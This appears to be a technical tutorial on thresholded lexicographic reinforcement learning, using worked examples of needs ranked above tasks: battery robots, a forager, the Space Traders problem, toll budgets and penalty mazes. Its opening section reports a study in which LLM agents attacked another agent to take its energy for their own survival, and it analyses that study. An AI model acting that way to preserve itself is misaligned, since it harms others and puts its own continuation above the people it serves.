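### Language models that risk their lives for a task

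In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put survival in conflict with a task. Their agents live on a 30 × 30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying put uses 1. An energy source provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out dies. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

In the task experiment, the prompt told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one condition, the way was safe. In the other, it led through poison, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". The table shows how often each model complied with the instruction:

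| Model | Safe path | Path through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per model and condition. If so, 33.3% means two of six trials, and the small drop for GPT-4o-mini could easily be chance. It is also unclear what compliance means here. The three models that always complied advanced about 6.7 steps north on the poisoned map, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one. They may have died on the way, in which case obeying the instruction achieved nothing.

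Poison also differs from a need that runs down, because the agent can avoid poison once and for all but must keep restoring its energy. Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami comes closer to testing such a need, though it assigns no task. Two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy and no food on the map, and each can kill the other to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the researchers added one sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials either way. For at least some models, the priority they give to their own survival seems to depend heavily on wording, so a designer who wants needs to come before the task, or the reverse, can't rely on a model to infer the order.

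### Turning the needs into ranked objectives

When TLO is used in the world with food, drink and gold, the top objectives should be the penalties for being out of range. The positive scores for eating and drinking don't belong there, because they have no upper limit and without a threshold would keep the agent eating.

If a level h should stay between L and U, the penalty can be

penalty(h) = −max(0, L − h) − max(0, h − U).

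For a range of 6 to 14, a level of 5 gives −1, a level of 16 gives −2, and any level within the range gives 0. A designer who considers hunger worse than overeating can instead rank the two parts of the penalty separately, with hunger first.

The sum of these penalties can never exceed zero, so a threshold of zero clips no values and TLO becomes a strict lexicographic order. The agent then prefers an action with an expected penalty of 0.02 to one with 0.03, no matter how much gold the second would bring. With a threshold slightly below zero, such as −0.1, both actions are acceptable, and the agent chooses the one that brings more gold.

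The objective also has to allow for needs that return after the agent meets them. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for each unit of food it eats and sets a threshold of 6 on the total eaten. That total never falls, so after six units the need counts as met permanently, and the agent can starve while it collects gold. A penalty based on the current food level avoids this because the level drops as the agent uses up its food. The level must also be part of the state, as it is in Pihlakas's environments, so that an agent with a Markov policy can look for food when the level is 3 and for gold when it is 9.

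TLQ applies its threshold to Q-values, which here are expected sums of future penalties. A designer can also set a threshold on the food or water level, which is easier to picture but has its own problems.

### A battery and a distant coin

Suppose a robot's battery holds 10 units and the robot uses one unit per step. A coin lies d steps from the charger. The round trip takes 2d steps, so a robot that leaves fully charged returns with 10 − 2d units. If its level may never fall below a threshold τ, the trip is allowed only when

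10 − 2d ≥ τ.

| Threshold τ | Farthest coin the robot may fetch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 steps |
| 2 | 4 steps |
| 4 | 3 steps |
| 6 | 2 steps |

Even if the robot starts with a full battery of 10 units, it returns from a coin 4 steps away with only 2. Any threshold above 2 therefore rules out the coin, however much the robot learns. With a threshold of 3, the robot would be one unit short only at the moment it reaches the charger, but TLO still gives up the coin to avoid this.

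The threshold is still useful if it provides a margin for delays. With τ = 2, the robot can lose two steps to an obstacle and still get home. Each extra 2 units of margin shorten the robot's range by one step, so a designer who raises τ trades coins for safety, even though the ranking itself allows no such trade.

To apply the rule, the robot has to plan the whole trip. It would be simpler to check only the present level, with a rule such as "below 6, go and charge; at 6 or above, go for the coin". Suppose the charger adds one unit per step and the coin is 4 steps away:

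| Step | Position | Level | Need met? | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At the charger | 6 | Yes | Leave for the coin |
| 1 | 1 step away | 5 | No | Turn back |
| 2 | At the charger | 4 | No | Charge |
| 3 | At the charger | 5 | No | Charge |
| 4 | At the charger | 6 | Yes | Leave for the coin |

The robot repeats this cycle and never reaches the coin. It keeps enough energy to survive but spends half its time on walks that achieve nothing. A short test could miss the problem, because a robot that starts with a full battery does collect one coin. It reaches the coin with 6 units left and gets home with 2. It then leaves too early, after charging only to 6, and never fetches another coin.

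Lowering the threshold to 2 creates a different problem. A robot that starts full can stay near the coin until its level drops below 2, and it then turns back with 1 unit left and 4 steps to go. To reach the charger with τ units left from x steps away, it needs at least τ + x units. For τ = 2, that means 3 units one step away and 6 at the coin, so no fixed level is right everywhere.

### Separate levels for starting and stopping

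The robot in the table turns back so soon because it stops and restarts charging at the same level. A household thermostat avoids the equivalent problem by using two temperatures, which engineers call hysteresis. It may switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds.

The robot can likewise go back to charge when its level falls to 6 and keep charging until the level reaches 10. It leaves with 10 units, reaches the coin with 6, collects it and returns with 2. Recharging to 10 takes eight steps, so the robot collects one coin every 16 steps.

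Both levels have to suit the distance. Let H be the level at which charging stops, L the level at which the robot heads back, and d the farthest it goes from the charger. The robot reaches the coin before it has to turn back only if H − L is at least d. It gets home with at least τ only if L − d is at least τ. Together these conditions give

τ + d ≤ L ≤ H − d.

For H = 10, d = 4 and τ = 2, the only level that works is L = 6. With τ = 0, any level from 4 to 6 works. With τ = 3, no level works, because L would have to be at least 7 and at most 6. Separate levels stop the robot from turning back when it doesn't need to, but they don't let it travel any farther than the earlier rule allowed.

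6 no longer has the same meaning as a threshold in the planning rule. The robot's level regularly falls below 6 on the way home, which is harmless as long as it doesn't fall below τ. If a designer never lets the level fall below 6, the robot can only collect coins within 2 steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also use the word hysteresis, but they mean the band around the target where they apply no penalty. This band alone does not stop the switching, because if a robot leaves the charger as soon as its battery level enters the band, the level will drop below the band again after one step.

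The same switching can occur between two needs. Suppose food ranks above water, the two are 3 steps apart, and both thresholds are 6. An agent eats until its food level is exactly 6, then sets off for the water. After one step its food level is 5, which is below the threshold, so it turns back to eat. Its water level keeps falling, and it eventually dies of thirst. If eating and drinking are quick enough, the agent could have met both needs by eating its fill before going to drink. The ranking failed only because the agent reapplied it to its current levels at every step.

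TLO can use separate energy levels for starting and stopping charging if the threshold can change. While the robot is working, the energy threshold is 6. When its energy falls to 6, the robot switches to charging and the threshold rises to 10, where it stays until the battery is full. At the charger with 6 units, the robot then has a shortfall of 4, so it keeps charging.

The robot does need to remember whether it is charging or working. At the charger with a level of 7, it should stay if it has been charging, but leave if it has just come back from a coin one step away with energy to spare. Its position and battery level are the same in both cases, so a Markov policy that depends only on those two must choose the same action. A simple form of state augmentation solves this by adding one bit to the state to record whether the robot is charging or working.

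## Space Traders: when the right action depends on what has already happened

The robot's extra bit records what it has decided to do. An agent may also need a record of what it has already received.

Suppose a forager needs 3 units of food a day, and this need ranks above its work. In the morning it finds 3 units or nothing, with equal probability. In the afternoon it can either work or gather 3 more units from a reliable spot. The best plan is to gather food in the afternoon only if it found nothing in the morning. The forager then gets exactly 3 units every day and works half its afternoons on average.

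A Markov policy can't follow this plan if the state contains only the time of day and the forager's position. The forager is in the same place at noon whatever happened in the morning, so the policy has to treat both cases alike, though it can choose its action at random.

| Afternoon plan | Average food | Days below 3 units | Afternoons worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 4.5 | None | None |
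| Always work | 1.5 | Half | All |
| Toss a coin | 3 | A quarter | Half |
| Forage after a bad morning | 3 | None | Half |
| Forage after a good morning | 3 | Half | Half |

The coin toss meets the threshold on average, but on a quarter of days the forager has a bad morning, works all afternoon and eats nothing. The perverse plan in the last row also averages 3 units, though the forager eats 6 on good days and none on bad ones.

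TLQ would forage every afternoon because it compares only future food with the threshold, and from noon on, foraging is worth 3 units of food and working none. Even after a good morning, the forager would give up an afternoon's work for food it doesn't need.

### Enough on average, or enough every day

The coin toss is acceptable or not depending on whether the threshold applies to the average over many episodes or to each one. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here a single day. Roijers and colleagues call the two criteria the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR). "Scalarised" means turned into a single score. SER averages the returns first and then scores the average, while ESR scores each episode first and then averages the scores. For the forager's food, with threshold τ, the two are

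SER: min(τ, expected food)

ESR: expected value of min(τ, food).

With τ = 3, the last three plans in the table all have an SER value of 3. Their ESR values are 2.25 for the coin toss, 3 for foraging after a bad morning and 1.5 for foraging after a good one. Under ESR, a surplus on one day can't make up for hunger on another.

In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) illustrate ESR with a medical treatment that may cure a patient but has side effects. Each patient is treated once and cares about that one outcome. They illustrate SER with an employee who wants to spend less time commuting. Driving may be the best choice on average, even if an accident occasionally makes it much slower.

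A need that an agent must meet to survive is more like the treatment, because a dead forager can't benefit from a later surplus. SER can still suit a company that sends out a hundred robots and can tolerate losing a few.

### Treasure at the end and rewards along the way

TLQ can go wrong even in a fully predictable world if the agent receives part of its reward before the episode ends.

Vamplew and colleagues' 2011 tests of TLQ included Deep Sea Treasure, a benchmark in which a submarine searches a grid for treasure and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. TLQ worked on this benchmark, where the agent can set a threshold on the treasure's value and then minimise the time. Tercan and Prabhu report that TLQ did much better than a weighted sum on problems where most of the good compromises lie inside the outer edge of the Pareto front, as plan B did among the robot's three plans.

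The treasure is an endpoint objective, which the agent receives only when the episode ends. Suppose the threshold is 50 and there is no discounting. A submarine heading for a treasure worth 60 has a future treasure return of 60 at every point on the way, which is also its total for the episode. TLQ's use of future return alone therefore makes no difference here.

When the agent also received rewards along the way, the weighted sum did better than TLQ. Tercan and Prabhu explain that TLQ can't take account of rewards already received. If the submarine has picked up 30 units en route, it needs only 20 more to reach 50, but TLQ still requires another 50. The submarine may therefore pass up a nearby treasure worth 25 and sail to a distant one. Food and energy are usually path objectives, because the agent gains and uses them throughout the episode.

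Both the submarine and the forager can solve the problem by remembering what they have already received and adding it to their Q-values before applying the threshold. After a good morning, the forager compares 3 + 3 = 6 units with 3 + 0 = 3. Both meet the threshold, so the forager works. After a bad morning, it compares 3 with 0. Only 3 meets the threshold, so it forages.

### Two planets and three routes

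Remembering past rewards is not always enough to choose the right action. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a small problem called Space Traders. A trader starts at its home planet A, delivers a shipment to planet B and returns with the payment. It chooses one of three routes in each direction. The indirect route is slow but safe, the direct route carries a risk of pirate attack, and the teleporter is instantaneous but fails more often than the direct route. A failure on either leg ends the mission.

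| Route | Success, A to B | Mean time, A to B | Success, B to A | Mean time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect (I) | 1 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Direct (D) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| Teleport (T) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The first objective gives a reward of 1 if the trader gets home and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability of success. The threshold for this objective is 0.88. The second objective is to take as little time as possible. With three choices on each of two planets, there are nine deterministic policies. The policy DI, for example, means going direct on the way out and indirect on the way back.

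| Policy | Probability of success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | 22 |
| DI | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| ID | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 |

Only II, DI and ID meet the threshold, and DI is the fastest of them. (The mean times include failed missions, which end early. A completed DI trip takes 16 units of time, but one that pirates stop on the way out takes only 1.)

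Q-learning with TLO settles on ID instead. At planet B, teleporting succeeds with probability 0.85, which is below the threshold of 0.88. The direct and indirect routes both meet it, with 0.9 and 1, so the trader chooses the direct route, which is faster. This leaves only ID, DD and TD to choose from at A, and only ID meets the threshold. ID is exactly as safe as DI but takes 5.4 units longer on average, so DI Pareto-dominates it.

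The right choice at B depends on how the trader got there. If it took the safe route out, it can take a 10% risk on the way home and still meet the required 0.88 probability of success. If it took the direct route, it has already run a 10% risk, so the return leg must succeed with probability at least 0.88 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.978. But the trader receives no reward for the first objective before reaching B on either route, so a record of its past rewards for that objective is 0 in both cases.

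Space Traders also differs from the forager's problem in that its best deterministic policy is Markov. This policy, DI, takes the direct route from A and the indirect route from B. Q-learning could represent it but doesn't find it, because it selects the action at B without accounting for the missions that ended before reaching B.

In some problems even a complete memory of the episode is not enough. Vamplew and colleagues reproduce an example by Bryce and colleagues from research on planning. An action costs 1 and leads to one of two branches, each with a choice of two plans:

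| Branch | Probability | Plan | Cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | Careful | 50 | 1 |
| First | 0.2 | Cheap | 10 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | Careful | 30 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.8 | Cheap | 0 | 0 |

The overall probability of success must be at least 0.6. An agent that applies this threshold within each branch chooses the careful plan on both, at an expected cost of 35. But the lower-cost plan on the first branch and the careful plan on the second succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7, at a cost of 27. The agent has to know what it would have done on the second branch to see that the lower-cost plan is acceptable on the first.

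Applying the threshold to each episode would remove this difficulty. But a single mission either succeeds or fails, so the trader could meet a threshold of 0.88 every time only by always succeeding. It would have to follow II, which takes 22 units and which Vamplew and colleagues consider far worse for the user than DI.

A trader that chooses randomly between TI and II, following TI with probability 0.65, beats DI on both counts: it succeeds with probability 0.9025 in a mean time of 13.225. Raising the probability of TI to 0.8 would meet the threshold exactly and cut the mean time to 11.2. Vamplew and colleagues caution that such varied behaviour doesn't suit every application. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) had earlier tested two algorithms that change their policy over time, and both did substantially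 better than fixed deterministic policies.

### Attempts to teach the trader

Ding and colleagues tried to get Q-learning to find the best deterministic policy under SER. They ran each method 20 times for 20,000 episodes and counted how often it finished with that policy. Their baseline already records the average rewards for the actions taken so far, rather than the rewards actually received. This suits SER better than ESR. The forager's mornings bring 1.5 units on average, so with this record it could not tell a good morning from a bad one and would forage every afternoon.

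They tested three remedies:

- The first changes the rewards. A failed mission now brings −1 for the first objective, and the threshold becomes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76.
- The second, MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning), estimates how often the trader reaches each state and what it earns in episodes where it doesn't reach it.
- The third makes the trader choose one of the nine policies at the start and stick to it for the whole mission.

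The next table shows how many of the 20 runs ended with the best policy. It includes counts from Ding and colleagues' 2024 preprint of the study. The learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves a Q-value, either stayed constant or shrank to zero during training.

| Method | Version of the problem | Constant rate | Shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | 10 | 20 |
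| Penalty for failure | Delayed penalty | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | Travel times swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing a whole policy | Original | 14 | 20 |

The penalty works because it makes the trader's accumulated reward at B reflect the risk of the outward trip. The direct route from A now gives an average first reward of −0.1. At B, the direct route home has a value of 0.8, and −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7 is below the new threshold of 0.76. The indirect route gives −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the trader takes it. Ding and colleagues then added a state that delays the penalty for a failed direct trip. The accumulated reward of a trader who reaches B then no longer includes the −0.1, so the trader goes back to ID.

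MOSS scores each action at B by its average over all missions:

probability of reaching B × value if the trader reaches B + probability of not reaching B × value otherwise.

After a direct trip out, the direct route home scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81 and the indirect route scores 0.9, so MOSS correctly chooses the indirect one. MOSS fails when the travel times of the two legs are swapped, which makes ID the best policy. A trader following ID always reaches B, but during training it sometimes tries riskier routes out and fails, and MOSS includes these failures when it estimates the probability of reaching B. If more than about 2.2% of missions never reach B, the direct route home scores below 0.88 and MOSS rejects it. MOSS should estimate this probability only from missions that follow the policy it is evaluating.

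Choosing a whole policy in advance avoids both problems. In the published version, this method with a shrinking learning rate missed the best policy in only one trial across all variants of the problem. But the number of deterministic policies to choose from is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Four moves on the 25 tiles of Pihlakas's gridworld give 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, policies, before counting the different levels of food and drink.

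Ding and colleagues also mention K-learning, a 2024 algorithm that uses the whole history of the episode and finds the best policy in most runs. But the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a whole policy directly, may be more practical.

### Small errors near the threshold

Ding and colleagues attribute the six failed runs of whole-policy choice at a constant learning rate to noise in the Q-values. Decisions at B can't be the cause, because the trader makes none there. DI succeeds with probability 0.9, only 0.02 above the threshold. A running average with their learning rate of 0.01 would typically stray from the true value by about 0.02, so a few unlucky missions can make DI look unacceptable. A few lucky ones can make TI look safe enough, and TI is much faster. In one run, even DD, with a true success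 probability of 0.81, twice appeared to meet the threshold after several lucky missions in a row.

In ordinary Q-learning, if an error of 0.02 makes the wrong action look best, the agent loses at most 0.02. With a threshold, it can lose far more, because of the same jumps that break the usual convergence proof for ordered objectives.

The switching also disturbs learning in earlier states. If the trader's preference at B keeps changing between the direct and indirect routes, its Q-values at A mix the values of both routes and are accurate for neither.

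Shrinking the learning rate lets the estimates settle, but it doesn't correct the method. With this change, all 20 baseline runs ended in ID, up from 13. Ding and colleagues expect noise to be a greater problem with neural networks, which add their own approximation errors.

### Putting the budget into the state

State augmentation is a more systematic way to remember the past when the limit is on what the agent spends or collects within an episode. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate it with a driver crossing the country on toll roads. The driver's company reimburses tolls up to a budget B, so spending less than B has no advantage. The trip ends at any of several destinations, each of which brings a certain amount of pleasure. The driver's first priority is to stay within the budget, and the second is pleasure.

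The ordinary state is the city s. Tercan and Prabhu replace it with a pair (s, c), where c is the budget left. The driver starts at (s₀, B), and each road with toll h changes the state from (s, c) to (s′, c − h). The two objectives then become a single reward:

- 0 in every city before the destination;
- the pleasure of the destination, a positive number, if c is at least 0 on arrival;
- λc if c is negative, where λ is a positive number.

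The proof that this preserves the thresholded order has three cases. If two trips both stay within the budget, the more pleasant one gets a higher reward. If only one does, it gets a positive reward and the other gets a negative one. If both overspend, the one that overspends by less gets a higher reward.

Suppose the budget is 20 and the driver reaches a junction from which one road leads to the coast and another to a village. The coast costs 10 in tolls and gives 8 units of pleasure. The village costs 4 and gives 3. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

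| Budget left at the junction | Coast | Village | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 3 | Coast |
| 5 | −5 | 3 | Village |

TLQ without the extra entry would choose the coast both times, because a future toll of 10 is within the budget of 20. A driver who has already paid 15 would then spend 25 in total. Without a record of the past, TLQ is too lenient with costs and too strict with food.

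The new problem has one reward, so standard algorithms and their convergence proofs apply. If the driver also gains pleasure along the way, Tercan and Prabhu either add the pleasure gained so far to the state or subtract a large constant from the reward for every trip that overspends. They warn that the reward may make learning hard. Until the driver learns to stay within the budget, every destination brings a negative reward and staying on the road brings 0, so the driver may learn never to arrive.

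Their proof compares finished trips, and random costs complicate the choice of route. Suppose the coast road costs 20 instead of 10 on one day in ten. A driver with 15 left then expects 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7 from the coast and 3 from the village, so it takes the coast road and accepts a 10% risk of overspending. It would choose the village only if λ were above 8.4. The designer therefore has to choose a weight again, which is as hard as it is in a weighted sum.

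The extra entry also multiplies the number of states. With 50 cities, tolls in whole dollars and c ranging from −40 to 20, the 50 states become 50 × 61 = 3,050. A second budget of the same size makes it 186,050. The increase is sometimes much smaller. The forager needs to record only whether it found food that morning, which doubles the number of afternoon states.

Having several thresholds adds another difficulty, because the single reward has to reflect which of them the agent can meet together. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the thresholds one at a time in order of priority and learning a new policy each time. But when the agent fails to find a policy that meets them all, it is hard to tell whether none exists or the agent needs more training.

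### When the need's own level is enough

A battery level often serves the same purpose as the driver's extra entry. The remaining charge is the initial charge plus what the robot has gained minus what it has used, just as c is the budget minus the tolls. If the forager's state included a food level that started at 0 each day, the level would be 3 after a good morning and 0 after a bad one, so a Markov policy could work at 3 and forage at 0. The agent needs no other record of the past to keep its level within range, provided that future levels depend only on the present state and its actions.

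The same is true if the need is a sum of penalties for being out of range and the threshold is zero. The agent can't undo past penalties, so it can only keep future ones as small as possible. With a threshold below zero, the past matters again. Suppose the penalties may add up to 1 over a day. One robot was a unit short this morning and another was not, and both now have a level of 8. Only the first has used up its allowance, but TLQ would allow each of them another 1 in penalties.

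A threshold on an average causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot's hourly energy readings must average at least 6 over four hours. One robot's first two readings are 9 and 6, and another's are 3 and 6. Both are at 6 now, but the first needs to average only 4.5 over the next two hours, while the second needs 7.5. The first can collect coins, but the second has to charge. To choose correctly, the agent's state must include the running total and the number of hours left.

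The level also doesn't show how much an agent has taken in if the agent has been using energy too. Suppose each agent may take at most 8 units a day from a shared store. An agent that has taken 7 units and used 2 has the same level as one that has taken 5 and used none, but the first may take only 1 more unit and the second may take 3.

A limit on risk is harder to handle. A robot can reach planet B with a full battery by the safe route or by one that destroys a tenth of the robots that take it, so its battery level doesn't show which route it took. In Space Traders, adding the probability of having survived this far (1 or 0.9) to the state would be enough, if the agent knew that probability. In the example by Bryce and colleagues, the agent would also need to know its plan for the branch it didn't take.

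## A maze with penalty tiles: why one threshold does not fit every state

A threshold can fail even when the agent, unlike the forager and the trader, doesn't need to know anything about the past. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger, and some floor tiles on the way cost it coins. The best move from each tile is the same however the robot got there, so a Markov policy is enough. Tercan and Prabhu built two small mazes of this kind in which TLQ still can't learn a sensible route, because no single threshold suits every tile.

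In the original mazes, the agent has to reach a goal and is penalized for stepping on bad tiles. If we read the goal as a charger and the penalty as lost coins, the mazes are an example of a need ranked above a task.

### Which combinations TLQ can handle

Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives by whether they are endpoint or path objectives and by whether they give the agent a reason to finish the episode. They call an objective terminating if an episode that never ends earns less on it than one that does. Saving time is terminating because each extra step lowers the reward, but avoiding collisions is not, since a car can avoid them by staying parked.

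They then list the combinations for which there was evidence:

| Higher objective | Lower objective | TLQ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked | Deep Sea Treasure |
| Endpoint, not terminating | Not specified | Worked | Urban driving |
| Path | Not specified | Failed | Vamplew and colleagues' 2011 tests |
| Endpoint, terminating | Not terminating | Failed | The mazes |

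The two successes are case studies, and Tercan and Prabhu note that the papers that report them make no general claims. TLQ also failed in a later test that belongs in the first row. The agent made five left-or-right choices to reach one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients, and TLQ did not find the fruit that matched the preferences. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that TLQ may struggle as the number of objectives grows.

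A need ranked above an open-ended task usually falls into one of the failing rows. Eating throughout the day is a path objective. Reaching a charger is a terminating endpoint objective, but collecting coins is not terminating, because a robot can keep doing so forever.

### A charger two steps away

In the shorter maze, the robot starts at (1,0) and the charger is at (1,2), two tiles up. The tile between them costs 5 coins. The robot can avoid it by going right, up twice and then left, which takes four steps. If it tries to leave the grid, it stays where it is, so it can wait by pushing against the edge.

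Suppose reaching the charger gives the robot 10 units of charge, and γ is 0.9. Each Q-value for charge assumes that the robot takes the given action and then follows the shortest path to the charger.

| Position | Action | Steps until charged | Q-value for charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Up, across the bad tile | 2 | 9 |
| Start | Wait | 3 | 8.1 |
| Start | Right, to begin the detour | 4 | 7.29 |
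| Beside the charger, at (2,2) | Left, onto the charger | 1 | 10 |
| Beside the charger, at (2,2) | Wait | 2 | 9 |

The sensible policy is to take the detour and then step onto the charger. It delivers the full charge and costs no coins.

With a threshold of 10, only the last step reaches it. At every other step, all the actions fall short, so TLQ picks the one with the highest value for charge, and the coins don't affect its choice. At the start, the agent goes straight across the bad tile. Lowering the threshold makes no difference under Gabor and colleagues' recursion, because the second-to-last step always falls below the threshold, as it did for the ass.

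Later versions of TLQ store uncut Q-values, so a lower threshold does let more actions through. The result at the start depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | Actions that meet it at the start | Behaviour at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8.1 | At most the direct route | Crosses the bad tile |
| Above 7.29, up to 8.1 | Direct route, waiting | Waits for ever |
| 7.29 or below | Direct route, waiting, detour | Waits or begins the detour |

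Waiting costs no coins, so it beats the direct route as soon as it meets the threshold. Once the detour meets the threshold too, it ties with waiting on both objectives. The same tie occurs beside the charger, where waiting has a value of 9. A robot that breaks ties at random will eventually reach the charger, but one that always breaks them the same way may never get there.

Without discounting, every action has a charge value of 10, because the robot can always reach the charger later. All actions then meet the threshold, and the robot has no incentive to ever reach the charger. Vamplew and colleagues also used no discounting in Deep Sea Treasure, but the lower objective there was to save time. Tercan and Prabhu think this is why the problem did not appear in those tests, since a submarine that is penalized for every step has an incentive to reach some treasure.

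These failures come from using one number to represent both the size of a charge and its distance. After discounting, a full charge four steps away has a value of 7.29, the same as an immediate charge of 7.29 units, so a threshold on that value cannot distinguish between them.

### Slack in place of a threshold

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* replaced fixed thresholds with slack, partly because neural networks estimate Q-values poorly. Its safety objective gives −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Under the cut recursion, with a threshold of −0.5 and γ = 0.99, underestimating the next state's value by just over 0.005 pushes a perfectly safe action below the threshold. With slack, the agent compares each action with the best one in the same state, so an error that lowers all the estimates equally doesn't change which actions pass.

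Slack looks promising for the maze because it adapts to the distance from the charger. But Tercan and Prabhu show that a single slack δ for the whole maze faces conflicting requirements. Write R for the charge received on arrival. Beside the charger, the slack has to rule out waiting:

γR < R − δ, so δ < R(1 − γ).

At the start, it has to allow the detour:

γ³R ≥ γR − δ, so δ ≥ Rγ(1 − γ²).

With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the slack would have to be less than 1 and at least 1.71. Both conditions can hold only if 1 − γ > γ(1 − γ²). Dividing by 1 − γ gives 1 > γ + γ², which is true only for γ below about 0.62.

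Such a low discount factor would make the robot very short-sighted, since at γ = 0.6 a reward ten steps later counts for about 0.6% of its value. Tercan and Prabhu also point out that γ is normally a fixed part of the problem, with a value close to 1, and that finding a suitable γ would require the Q-values the agent is trying to learn.

Even a low γ is not enough if the robot can wait at the start. With γ = 0.5 and a slack of 4, both conditions above hold. At the start, the direct route is worth 5, waiting 2.5 and the detour 1.25. Any action worth at least 1 is within the slack, so the robot may begin the detour, but it may also wait forever.

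This happens for every discount factor. Waiting one step loses a fraction 1 − γ of the best available value, while a two-step detour loses 1 − γ², which is always more, so any slack that allows the detour also allows waiting on the same tile. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* supports the same conclusion with a guarantee that an agent giving up at most δ at each step loses at most δ ÷ (1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.9, a slack of 1 allows a loss of up to 10, which is the entire charge.

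Tercan and Prabhu also consider a relative slack, which accepts any action worth at least a certain share of the best. For γ = 0.9, a slack that allows the detour must accept a loss of 19%, so it also allows waiting, which loses only 10%. They describe the problem as a detour that the agent can take again and again, because at each choice it compares the action only with what is still available and ignores how much it has already given up.

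Changing the reward doesn't help either. Suppose the robot receives −1 for every step that doesn't end at the charger, and rewards aren't discounted. At the start, the direct route is worth −1, waiting −2 and the detour −3. Allowing the detour requires a slack of 2, but a slack of 1 is enough to let the robot wait beside the charger.

### Severe and mild tiles

The longer maze has a different problem, which remains even if the lower objective also pushes the robot to finish. The direct route takes ten steps and crosses four rows of bad tiles. The rows nearest the start and the charger have severe tiles, with a penalty of 5, and the two rows in between have mild tiles, with a penalty of 4. According to Tercan and Prabhu, avoiding any of these rows takes two extra steps. They consider it natural to avoid the severe tiles and cross the mild ones, since each detour is the same length but going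 around a severe tile avoids a larger penalty.

The table uses the same charge of 10 and γ = 0.9. It compares going straight with making a detour just before three of the rows.

| Position | Tiles ahead | Straight on | Detour | Loss | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the start | Severe | 3.87 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 19% |
| (1,6) | Mild | 7.29 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 19% |
| (1,8), near the charger | Severe | 9.00 | 7.29 | 1.71 | 19% |

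A fixed threshold has to be 3.14 or lower to allow the detour at the start. The detour around the mild tiles is worth 5.90, which also meets that threshold, so the robot takes it too. With a higher threshold, such as 5, the robot crosses the severe tiles at the start but still takes both later detours.

A slack causes the reverse problem. It must be at least 1.71 to allow the detour near the charger, but less than 1.39 to rule out the detour at (1,6). A slack of 0.8 lets the robot avoid the severe tiles at the start but not those near the charger. For any discount factor γ below 1, the loss from the same two-step detour grows as the robot approaches the charger, so changing γ doesn't remove the conflict.

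A relative slack treats all the detours alike, because each loses 19%. It allows either all of them or none.

The designer could set a different threshold for each tile. The threshold would have to be at most 3.14 at the start to allow the detour there, and above 5.90 at (1,6) to rule out the detour there. But choosing these numbers requires knowing how far each tile is from the charger and which tiles lie ahead, and a designer who knew that could write down the route directly.

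### Three attempted repairs

Tercan and Prabhu attribute the robot's failure to arrive to optimism. Each time the robot waits, it expects to move at the next step, as the ass with exact food values does.

Tercan and Prabhu first tried SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates a Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. If the robot keeps waiting, the value of waiting should therefore fall until it no longer meets the threshold. But SARSA is only guaranteed to converge if the policy eventually becomes greedy, always taking the action with the highest Q-value. A thresholded policy gives up some charge to save coins, so it never becomes greedy with respect to charge. In their experiments, the policy oscillated constantly.

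The second attempt, cyclic action selection, gives the lower objective its own threshold or slack and then returns to the higher one. The robot first keeps the actions that are acceptable for charge, then narrows these to the ones acceptable for coins, and finally takes the one with the highest value for charge. This works beside the charger, where neither waiting nor stepping onto the charger loses any coins. The robot steps onto it because that action has a charge value of 10, compared with 9 for waiting.

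At the start, however, choosing by the exact Q-values leads to the wrong action. Once the robot has ruled out the bad tile, it chooses between waiting, worth 8.1, and the detour, worth 7.29. It waits, and since nothing has changed at the next step, it waits again. Tercan and Prabhu found that success was highly sensitive to the two settings, which interact in complicated ways. They also object to needing a limit on an objective that was supposed to have none, and the problem in the longer maze remains.

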